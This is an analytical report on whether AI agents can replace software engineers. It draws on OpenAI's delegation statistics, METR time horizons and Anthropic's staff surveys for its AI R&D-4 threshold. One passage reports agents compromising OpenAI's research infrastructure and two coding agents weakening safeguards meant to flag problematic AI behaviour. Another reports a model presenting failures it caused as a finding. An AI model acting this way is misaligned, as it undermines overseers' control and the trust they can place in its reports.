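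In February 2026 an engineer at Cloudflare used agents to rebuild most of Next.js in about a week for $1,100. sysdesign-wiki's *AI-assisted codebase rewrite* summarises Cloudflare's account, which names four conditions for the result, including a well-specified target. Cloudflare says the method wouldn't have worked nearly as well if any one of them had been missing.

Mathematics gives a little more evidence. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with Lean code. Three of the papers, which had a sign error, were retracted, and none of the three had Lean code. This is a small sample, and the three may share a single mistake, but a proof checker should catch that kind of error.

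A checker can't verify that an agent is solving the right problem. Xena advises testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it. 华尔街见闻 reports that Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was for exactly the statement in Lean's main mathematical library. That was possible because people had already agreed on the statement, but software projects rarely have such a precise specification.

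Plenty of ordinary engineering work can be partly checked. An agent moving a billing system to a new database can produce last year's invoices with both versions and compare them. It has no such reference for a new discount scheme, so someone has to decide what the scheme should do before anyone can write a useful test. An agent can write the tests, but if it has misunderstood the scheme, its tests may contain the same mistake.

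A good check can also take people years to build. Bun's test suite grew with the program from 2021, so the 11 days don't include the time people spent deciding how Bun should behave. A company with few tests would have to write them first, and might find that nobody remembers why the old program does what it does.

The Copilot runtime is the best evidence that the conclusion extends beyond projects with fixed goals, because its goal changed during the work. However, people reviewed the work regularly, and it took nine times as long as the Bun port. The slower pace could have come from the changing program, the review or the decision to replace the program gradually, and one project isn't enough to separate their effects. None of the five projects shows agents working for several days without help while users change what they want.

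### Projects that nobody publishes

Sumner started the port as a week-long experiment and didn't expect it to work. Peng wanted to see whether Claude could make progress on Fermat's Last Theorem, and it got further than Peng had expected. If either attempt had failed, it might well have gone unreported. Anthropic and GitHub also have a commercial reason to publicise successes because they sell coding agents. Lockwood urges caution about claims that support a company's valuation.

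*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists five large rewrites from recent months, by Shopify, X, Bun, Discord and GitHub. Shopify and Discord had announced theirs but not finished them. The list doesn't show how many companies attempted such rewrites, so it can't be used to estimate how often they succeed.

Even with this selection, the published projects are still evidence that agents can do such work, since one real success is enough to show that. But they can't be used to estimate how often agents succeed. Benchmarks count every attempt, so MirrorCode's 56% is better evidence of reliability than the Bun port is.

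A company planning its own port would need to know the failure rate, because failed attempts cost money too. If one attempt in three succeeded and each cost $165,000 in tokens, a finished port would cost $495,000 on average. The real figure would probably be lower, because engineers can abandon a bad attempt early. Sumner decided to go ahead after a few days, once a high share of Bun's tests were passing. A project without such tests might run for weeks before anyone could tell it was failing.

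## OpenAI's record of the tasks its researchers delegate

A company that records its employees' everyday use of agents can count failures as well as successes, which is impossible from a list of published projects. OpenAI released such figures twice in the autumn of 2026. In the first release, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026), it announced that it had met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

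OpenAI's claim is weak evidence that an agent could do a few days' work alone, because the definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on how much people may help. In the same post, OpenAI reports that agents still need a lot of steering. Even on tasks that would take a person only four to eight hours, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes over the previous six months. This finding is compatible with the claim, since other people direct and check an intern's work.

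OpenAI sells coding agents and had a public deadline to meet, so it had reasons to announce success on time. But the announcement wasn't pure promotion. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote about the dangers of faster AI progress that same weekend and called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily. OpenAI also said people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system.

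### Unaided success in March and October

OpenAI published newer figures on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The table gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed delegated tasks without human intervention, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
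|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate doubled for the shorter tasks and nearly tripled for the longer ones in seven months. Still, only about one in three day-long tasks that researchers handed over in October came back finished, with no further effort needed.

The other two-thirds included tasks that agents completed with help. If half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks still involved an intervention in October, agents completed about 70% of those tasks in total. When the help was only a one-line correction, the agent would have saved a researcher almost as much time as if it had worked alone.

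Neither rate covers a task of several days, but fitting METR's success curve to the two October rates gives a rough estimate. If the tasks in each band are treated as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the fitted curve has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes. It implies that agents would complete 17% of three-day tasks and 13% of five-day tasks without help. These estimates are fragile because the curve is fitted to only two points and the task lengths are well outside the range of the data. Even so, they are far below the 42% to 45% that METR's 27-hour horizon implied for a five-day task.

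The kind of work mattered even more than its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. A monitoring agent mostly has to notice when a measurement goes wrong, and it could run for days on a job that would take only a few hours of a person's attention. Serving code has to be fast as well as correct, and some of its faults may appear only under heavy use.

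Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the second result as a 75% failure rate on complex inference coding tasks. That is probably too harsh, because the 25% success rate counts only tasks that agents completed unaided, and the other 75% presumably includes some they finished after a correction. But inference coding is closer than checking training runs to what engineers at other software companies do, and agents succeeded at it much less often.

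### How OpenAI judges success and human time

For the September post, OpenAI estimated how long each task would have taken a person, rather than timing people on each one. The estimates came from what OpenAI calls an agentic classifier, an AI system that examines the work and sorts it into categories. OpenAI used the estimated times as a stand-in for difficulty, then compared success rates on the tasks whose actual outcomes it could determine.

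OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier labeled uncertain. It also dropped points from its graph of success rates if they were based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The second rule avoids small samples, but the first could change the results substantially. If 30 of 100 tasks had uncertain outcomes and agents succeeded on 46% of the other 70, the true success rate for all 100 could be between 32% and 62%. The direction of the error is hard to guess, because a researcher who leaves without commenting might be happy with the result or might have given up.

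An AI judge can also miss the most important faults. In Epoch AI's test, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit too low and then presented the resulting failures as a finding. If a researcher had accepted that report, an AI judge might well have recorded a success. The standard for success is also lower than a maintainer's standard for merging a change, unless the record includes the maintainer's decision.

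Errors in the time estimates make success seem to depend less on task length than it really does. Suppose agents complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 30% of six-hour tasks, and the classifier puts a fifth of each group in the other. If the groups are the same size, the measured success rates would be 70% and 40%. A curve through those rates would put the 80% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, at 28 minutes instead of the true one hour.

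OpenAI's measured success rates fall more slowly with task length than they would under Ord's constant rate of failure. At a constant rate, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so 46% on the shorter tasks would mean 21% on the longer ones. OpenAI measured 35%. Poor time estimates could produce that pattern, but so could real differences between tasks, since some kinds of work may be easy for agents at any length.

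OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so its September and November rates don't form a single series. The March and October rates use the same method. If the classifier overestimated or underestimated both rates by about the same amount, the rise between them would be more reliable than either rate.

### Changes in what researchers delegate

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents between March and October. Such a change could make the rise overstate or understate the models' improvement.

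Overall success rates can rise without any improvement in the agents, because researchers can delegate more of what they learn agents do well. For example, if researchers delegated only monitoring and serving code, with October's success rates, an increase in monitoring from 40% to 60% of tasks would raise overall success from 47% to 57%. Something like this may have happened. The September post classified agents' output by type of work and reported notable increases in run monitoring and technical help between January and August.

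Growth in monitoring's share of the work is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. In the same example, a rise of 23 percentage points, like the one OpenAI measured for two-to-four-hour tasks, would require that share to grow by 43 points. That is a very large shift for seven months, so better models and harnesses probably account for much of the improvement.

Researchers also hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents, which makes some of the progress harder to see. A three-hour task in October may be one that nobody would have tried to delegate in March. OpenAI says that higher-level and longer tasks have become more common. Researchers also run more agents at once, and someone with four agents working loses little by trying a task with only a one-in-five chance of success. A low success rate may therefore be a sign that researchers lose little when an agent fails.

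High-level planning was still a very small fraction of what agents wrote. OpenAI measured this using Epoch AI's classification of AI research, which has six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Because the measure counts tokens, it understates planning. Choosing the right experiment may take one sentence, while running it may take thousands of lines of code. But the result is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people still choose the research priorities.

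### Agent use, experiments and headcount

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so the ratio doesn't mean that each researcher had the equivalent of three extra colleagues.

The median researcher's daily use of agents grew from more than $600 worth of work in mid-August to $2,400 worth in October. At the 90th percentile, the October figure was $23,000. These figures use the prices OpenAI charges customers, so they overstate OpenAI's own costs if those prices include a profit. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI says the growth may also reflect more expensive models and changes in how the models and harnesses behave.

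Research output hasn't grown nearly as much. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Grendel1209 (2026) reads OpenAI's November charts as showing a tenfold rise in agent use since July and roughly eight times as many lines of code per contributor, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Experiments also need computing power, so if researchers were already using all they had, faster coding would let them prepare better experiments but not run many more. OpenAI had similarly warned in September that the tasks hardest to automate would take up more of researchers' time and become the bottlenecks.

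Agents seem to have taken over one part of some OpenAI employees' jobs. Several teams used to hold office hours, where researchers could bring experiments that weren't working. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions to spend the time on other improvements. Posts to one of the main internal support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that picked up the questions. This is good evidence that agents can replace a service that engineers provided, though the engineers on the team that stopped its sessions moved to other work rather than losing their jobs.

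A survey in the November post is more directly relevant to replacing engineers. The 101 respondents said what they would give up in exchange for three months of access to frontier coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power.

Taken literally, the headcount answer means that a team of six with agents would be about as good as a team of ten without them, so each person with agents would match about 1.7 people without. A company could use this large gain to cut a team of ten to six, but that wouldn't mean an agent could do the whole job of any of the four who left.

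The answer is also a guess about a hypothetical choice. Three months is short enough for a team to finish its current projects without noticing the loss of people who would have started the next ones. Losing agents would disrupt its work immediately, especially if they had written much of the code. A team's tenth member may also add less than its first, because people have to coordinate with one another. If so, losing four of ten people would reduce the team's output by less than 40%, and the gain from agents is smaller than the headcount alone suggests.

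Success rates and surveys also omit the harm that an agent can do to other people's work. On 20 July OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In October it reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. In a success rate, such a failure counts the same as a program that won't compile, but the harm can far outweigh what the agent would have saved. An unsupervised agent also has more time to cause such harm.

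### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

Naam, a futurist and novelist, uses this kind of company data to argue that forecasts based on METR's graph are badly wrong. The argument compares time horizons at 80% success from benchmarks with those from records of how OpenAI and Google employees use AI. Naam had already challenged predictions of runaway AI self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

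Google's data appear in the October 2026 model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes how Google built and tested the model. Naam calculated that the 26.7-hour benchmark estimate for the best models in September was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. Agents therefore reach 80% success only on tasks that would take a person up to about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

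The 12-minute figure is a plausible summary of OpenAI's results, because the curve through the October rates for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is also cautious overall. It finds that AI has not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end, but that some parts of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved.

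Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends predicted. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, predicted horizons 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's. Naam attributes the difference mainly to how tidy benchmarks are.

### How much of the gap the objections explain

The benchmark side of the comparison is the easiest to criticize. The 26.7 hours is converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Naam lists the choice of index among the objections he has received. Because the index is so general, a model that is unusually good at mathematics can get a longer software horizon than its software ability justifies. The conversion also extends a relationship between scores and horizons to models for which METR's older tasks were too easy.

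METR's newer 27-hour horizon at 50% success corresponds to roughly two to five hours at 80% success. That is still 10 to 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so the indirect conversion may account for most, but not all, of the 133-fold ratio.

Differences between models explain less. Naam acknowledges the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. Grendel1209 doubts that Anthropic could have gained so much from using AI in its own research when OpenAI, whose models aren't far behind, shows no comparable effect.

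Naam's figures already include a test of this objection. When he estimates benchmark horizons for the models that the two companies' data describe, rather than the best model available, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. A lead by Anthropic could therefore explain about a factor of four. This overlaps with the correction for the indirect conversion, so the two adjustments can't simply be multiplied.

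Impossible tasks could matter more, an objection Naam also lists. A researcher may ask an agent to find the bug behind a strange result when there is no bug, or to speed up code that is already as fast as the hardware allows. Other requests are so vague that a colleague would have asked a question before starting. If a fifth of delegated tasks are impossible, no agent can succeed on more than 80% of all delegated tasks, and an agent that fails even occasionally on the possible ones will have no 80% horizon.

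The next table shows how the horizons calculated from OpenAI's October rates would change if the same share of tasks were impossible at every length.

| Impossible tasks | Success on the other tasks, 2–4 hours | Success on the other tasks, 4–8 hours | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 35% | 2 h 13 min | 16 min |
| 10% | 51% | 39% | 3 h 1 min | 26 min |
| 20% | 58% | 44% | 4 h 8 min | 44 min |
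| 30% | 66% | 50% | 5 h 39 min | 1 h 17 min |

If 30% of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon would be nearly five times longer. With METR's newer measurements, the gap would then shrink to between twofold and fivefold. Taken at face value, OpenAI's rates imply that the 80% horizon rose only from 13 to 16 minutes between March and October. If 30% of the tasks were impossible in both months, it tripled from 25 to 77 minutes, which is close to the pace of METR's trend.

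OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, are broken, even though people prepared them for testing. A similar share of delegated tasks could be impossible, since a researcher may type a request in ten seconds. The comparison is loose, because a benchmark task can be broken just because its automatic test is faulty, and most delegated tasks have no such test. OpenAI also leaves out uncertain outcomes, which may remove some of the impossible tasks.

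Failures caused by vague requests, such as one that doesn't specify which of two datasets to use, should be treated separately because they are poor evidence about an agent's technical ability. A manager who wants to leave an agent alone for three days should still count them, because the agent could not finish the work unaided. Benchmarks avoid the problem because someone has already spent time clarifying the instructions, which is also part of an engineer's job.

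An hour may also mean different things in the two sets of data. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes OpenAI's tasks as taking researchers two to four hours. If the classifier's estimates assume a researcher who already knows OpenAI's systems, the same job would count as much longer on METR's scale, which uses newcomers' times. At 50% success, METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2 hours 13 minutes calculated from OpenAI's rates. That is within the 5-to-18-fold difference METR found between contractors and maintainers, so familiarity alone could explain the whole gap at that success rate. The ratio is probably smaller on longer tasks, though, and the kind of worker the estimates assume may vary from task to task.

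The last objection is that researchers don't delegate a random sample of their work. They may do easy ten-minute jobs themselves and hand over only the irritating ones, which would lower the success rate on short tasks and shorten the 80% horizon. But they may delegate the straightforward day-long jobs and keep those they expect an agent to get wrong. In that case, OpenAI's 35% would be higher than the rate for all its day-long tasks, and correcting for selection would widen the gap at that length.

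Together, these objections make a 133-fold gap in ability unlikely. They are a much weaker defense of the idea that an agent with a benchmark horizon of 27 hours can do three days of an employee's work. Most of them explain why delegated tasks are harder than benchmark tasks of the same stated length, and delegated tasks are the ones an employer needs done.

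## Anthropic's judgments of whether Claude could replace its engineers

OpenAI's success rates cover separate tasks, so they can't show whether an agent could do everything one employee does. Anthropic has asked its own staff that question because its safety policy requires extra precautions if the answer is yes.

### The threshold and the tests that stopped helping

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets levels of AI ability at which the company must do more to control risk. A model reaches one of them, AI R&D-4, when it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, such a model might speed up AI development so much that the company's ways of assessing and reducing risk would no longer work. Anthropic would then have to identify the main risks of the model pursuing harmful goals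 and explain how it had reduced them. It would also have to meet a security standard, which it already did.

Anthropic reserves AI R&D-4 for models that could dependably handle an entry-level researcher's long work, not just most of the short tasks. It has a lower checkpoint for software tasks that take two to eight hours. Meeting the AI R&D-4 standard would still be easier than replacing a typical engineer, because the standard is based on a beginner whose whole job can be done remotely.

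Anthropic used to rule out that a model had reached the threshold by showing that it failed automatic tests, though passing them wouldn't prove that it could do the job. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was passing most of them. In one test, the model has to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy calculation for an AI system. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. Opus 4.6 made it 190 times faster in the standard harness and 427 times faster in an experimental one. In another test, it made the training of a small language model 34 times faster, compared with four times for an expert's solution.

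Opus 4.6 failed a second 40-hour test, which was to write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language. It passed 98% of the basic checks but only 66% of the complex ones, short of the required 90%. Anthropic also noticed that the model sometimes kept working after it had a good solution and introduced bugs late in the run, which could spoil several days of good work if nobody told it to stop.

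With so many tests passed, Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out the threshold. It based its judgment mainly on a survey.

### Sixteen answers in February 2026

Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 had a greater than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, assuming improvements to the harness and tools. Eleven said it was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

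Anthropic then contacted the five who had said yes in some form. Several had given other answers that conflicted with a yes, for example that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic concluded that all five had either been judging a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and it reported the result as 0 out of 16. But elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic wrote that some respondents thought a powerful enough harness would already bring Opus 4.6 close to the threshold.

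Staff named two lasting weaknesses. The model couldn't manage a week-long task with the usual amount of ambiguity, and it didn't understand the organisation's priorities well enough to make trade-offs. They also said it missed a change's consequences when no test covered them, struggled to revise a plan when it learned something new, and lost track of large programs. Yet several thought it had enough raw ability for the job. With some human help, it sometimes finished an entry-level researcher's week-long task in less than a day.

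Both observations fit METR's measurements from the time. METR's corrected horizons for Opus 4.6 were about 12 hours at 50% success and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%. A curve through those two points gives a success rate of about 33% on a tidy 40-hour task. A model with that success rate would sometimes impress its users by finishing a week's work, but they couldn't safely leave it to manage a week's work on its own.

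Anthropic also examined how its engineers used Opus 4.6 and found a significant number of real research tasks that the model had failed and that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. This is better evidence against replacement than the survey because it comes from observed failures, not forecasts. Even so, Anthropic called its case for ruling out the threshold weaker than for any earlier model, and thought it very likely that models in the near future could cross it.

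### Problems with the survey

Anthropic relied on the same survey in a risk report that month. METR agreed in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but thought the survey was poor evidence for that conclusion.

The most serious fault was that the lowest probability staff could select was "less than 50%", so someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%. If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

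The wording may also have pushed people towards no. The key question appeared in a table about abilities that an entry-level researcher would have and that "we don't expect to see" from the model within three months. METR considered this a smaller problem, and thought the same of the decision to question only the people who had said yes. It saw only summaries of those conversations, but had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed people hard. Still, questioning only those people could lower the number of yes answers but not raise it. Some of the 11 who said no may also have misread the question, perhaps by imagining a more experienced colleague.

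One of the five never directly answered the question again. METR therefore thought Anthropic should have reported that, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no clear answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the risk report.

The sample was also small. If the 16 had been a random selection of staff, a result of zero would be compatible with up to 17% of all staff saying yes, at the 95% confidence level. The original result of five would be compatible with 11% to 59%. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a field of research. For future surveys, it recommended including more respondents, wording the questions neutrally and letting people choose any percentage.

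Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had already criticised the survey for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic had decided in advance to treat the threshold as ruled out if most respondents thought the model couldn't automate a junior researcher's job and most also thought it made them less than three times as productive. Greenblatt objected that a large minority could disagree without affecting the result. He argued that if a quarter of the staff thought the model could do the job, that would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that it could.

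Greenblatt agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.5, but partly because of evidence from outside the survey, such as METR's time horizons. He recommended lowering the cut-off, publishing the exact questions, surveying people who had used the model for more than a week or two, and creating new tests that would take a person that long.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic instead described the main question in detail, included people who weren't heavy users of the model, and set no cut-off. It said that if a model had crossed the threshold, it would expect many yes answers from most or all of its fields of work. That removes the majority rule but leaves the company to decide how many yes answers are enough. The first count was five out of 16 (31%), above the quarter that Greenblatt had considered strong evidence.

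Requiring agreement across most fields makes sense for a threshold about automating AI research in general, but an employer would also want to know about agreement in only some fields. If all five yes answers had come from people who maintain internal tools, and had held up in the follow-up, they would have suggested that the model could replace beginners in that kind of work.

### How far to trust the staff

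Anthropic's staff know things outside testers can't easily learn. They know what an entry-level colleague does all week, including duties nobody writes down, and they use new models before the public does. They can also tell a small mistake from one that would take a day to undo.

People's judgments of a model are less reliable when they have to predict what it could do with tools that don't exist yet. METR was especially doubtful about such predictions from people who had spent little time with the model. Anthropic acknowledges that asking only heavy users would create a different problem, because their work may be unusually easy to automate.

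Staff estimates of their own productivity show how much the results depend on who is surveyed. Heavy users surveyed about Opus 4.5 reported that the model made them a median of two times as productive, and a mean of more than three times, according to a thread that Wunan quoted on LessWrong. For Opus 4.6, a wider group of staff gave the same median but a lower mean, about two and a half times. Individual answers ranged from a gain of 30% to one of 700%. Opus 4.6 was the stronger model, so the lower mean probably reflects the change in who answered.

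People may also misjudge their own gains. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable by March 2025 and twice as valuable by March 2026. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects this is because they know of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them.

Anthropic has incentives both to say that Claude could replace its engineers and to say that it couldn't. The company sells AI and was preparing to sell its shares to the public in late 2026, so it can gain from a reputation for powerful models. But announcing that a model had crossed a danger threshold would bring new duties and probably public alarm. The incentive to say no was fairly weak for Opus 4.6, because Anthropic had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every frontier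 model more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold.

The staff's descriptions of what went wrong deserve more weight than their yes-or-no answers, because the descriptions come from experience with real work and resemble the faults Epoch AI found when it tested later models on its own jobs. A beginner who couldn't manage a week of ambiguous work would need much more of a manager's time, even if they wrote excellent code.

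### Judgments after February

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, was a large step up in ability. Anthropic attributed the gains to its staff's work but gave no details. Anthropic made its next clear statement about replacement in June, writing in the Claude Mythos 5 system card that the model "does not seem close" to substituting for its research scientists and engineers.

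The later statement sounds more confident than the February judgment, even though the models had become stronger. The two may not conflict, because the February question was about a beginner, whereas Anthropic's research scientists and engineers include experienced staff who choose projects and supervise others. A model could get much closer to replacing a beginner while remaining far from replacing the experienced staff.

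A policy that took effect in July has a threshold based on speed. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic must observe or expect its models to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the work, and automation of research must be a plausible cause. A company could meet both conditions without being able to replace any of its employees. METR had made a similar point about the February report, that progress could become far faster without full automation if AI did all the coding, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction of research.

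In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just below twofold. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a speedup above twofold plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

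In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from them was low. In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the new threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, thinks Anthropic already has.

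The table sets these judgments beside METR's horizons.

| Date | Subject | Anthropic's judgment | METR's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Could not automate an entry-level researcher's job | 5 h 20 min |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Could not do so, though 5 of 16 staff at first said it could or soon would | About 12 h |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | "Does not seem close" to substituting for research scientists and engineers | METR's tasks were unreliable above 16 h |
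| November 2026 | AI's effect on the company's progress | "May imminently meet" the threshold for twofold acceleration | Up to 27 h for public models, on new tasks |

The horizon more than doubled between the first two rows, while the official answer stayed the same. The horizon could still be relevant to replacement, because a yes-or-no answer changes only when a model reaches the threshold and can miss a lot of progress before then. Anthropic's growing uncertainty in February was a better sign of that progress. But the table is no evidence that a horizon of a day or more is enough, since Anthropic's staff wanted a model that could also organise a week of unclear work and know which parts mattered most to the company.

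### Who writes the code and who leads the work

Anthropic's figures for how much work Claude does look very different. In an October 2026 securities filing, it reported that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had given a figure of eight times the 2024 level for the second quarter. Anthropic cautioned that even this almost certainly overstated the true productivity gain, because it measured quantity and not quality. If the two figures use the same measure, code per engineer grew more than fivefold in about three months, but it is hard to believe that engineers got five times as much done.

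The 90% figure measures only who wrote the code. An engineer may spend a morning working out what a payment system should do, have Claude write it, reject the first version and approve the second. In that case, Claude wrote all the code, but the company still needed the engineer. The same was true of Sumner's port of Bun, where agents wrote hundreds of thousands of lines while one engineer kept changing how they worked.

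Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* comes closer to measuring responsibility. It introduced an index of how far Claude had automated the company's AI research and development, using a scale that Epoch AI had proposed. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, through AI assistance and collaboration to AL5, with no human involvement. Claude "leads" a piece of work at AL4, where the AI does most of a task from a high-level request and people only supervise.

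By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, compared with less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at the level of collaboration or above, and none of the measured work was fully autonomous. So for roughly two-thirds of the work, Claude took a large part but people still did some of it themselves.

Claude also did the rating, using a procedure described in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then assigned the rating.

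A Claude model may overrate Claude's contribution, particularly since Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Work records could also mislead it, because they contain everything an agent did but may not show the ten minutes in which a researcher noticed that the experiment was pointless and redirected it.

A steady bias of this kind wouldn't explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, so much of the increase is probably real. But it may look more sudden than it was. If many kinds of task were just below the line between collaboration and leading in February, a moderate improvement in the models could have moved them all across it together. This also makes the trend risky to extend, because the remaining tasks could be harder to automate than the earlier ones. Mowshowitz quotes one such extrapolation, by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's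 research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year.

Claude may need a supervisor's corrections even on work it leads, but entry-level researchers have supervisors too. Claude might be able to replace an entry-level researcher without full autonomy on anything, if it could lead nearly every kind of work in the job with no more supervision than a beginner gets. The overall 26% is far below that. It could also be an average of jobs in which Claude leads most of the work and jobs in which it leads almost none.

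### METR's assessment of Anthropic's progress

METR, an outside organization, assessed how much all this had helped in a report of 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal records of benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, but did not try unreleased models themselves.

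METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Most, but not all, of the METR staff involved held this view.

The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. Since October 2025, the score has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which amounts to nearly two years of earlier progress in one. This doesn't mean that the models are 1.9 times as capable or that each researcher gets 1.9 times as much done.

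This interval covers possible errors in each model's score, as Brinsa explains, but not the choice of which models to include. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and METR found that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Progress may also look faster because Anthropic had a relatively slow period before October 2025.

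Including models from all developers reduces the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, when the Mythos models appeared, and that its rate otherwise stayed the same. The newer unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more likely.

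METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. Its subjective estimate was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If AI caused 80% of the rate's increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

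METR also reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself. Researchers described "signs of life", early hints that such contributions could come soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, though much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

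Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which would help separate AI's contribution from other causes. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that removing the evidence made the assessment harder to check, but defended the removal on commercial grounds.

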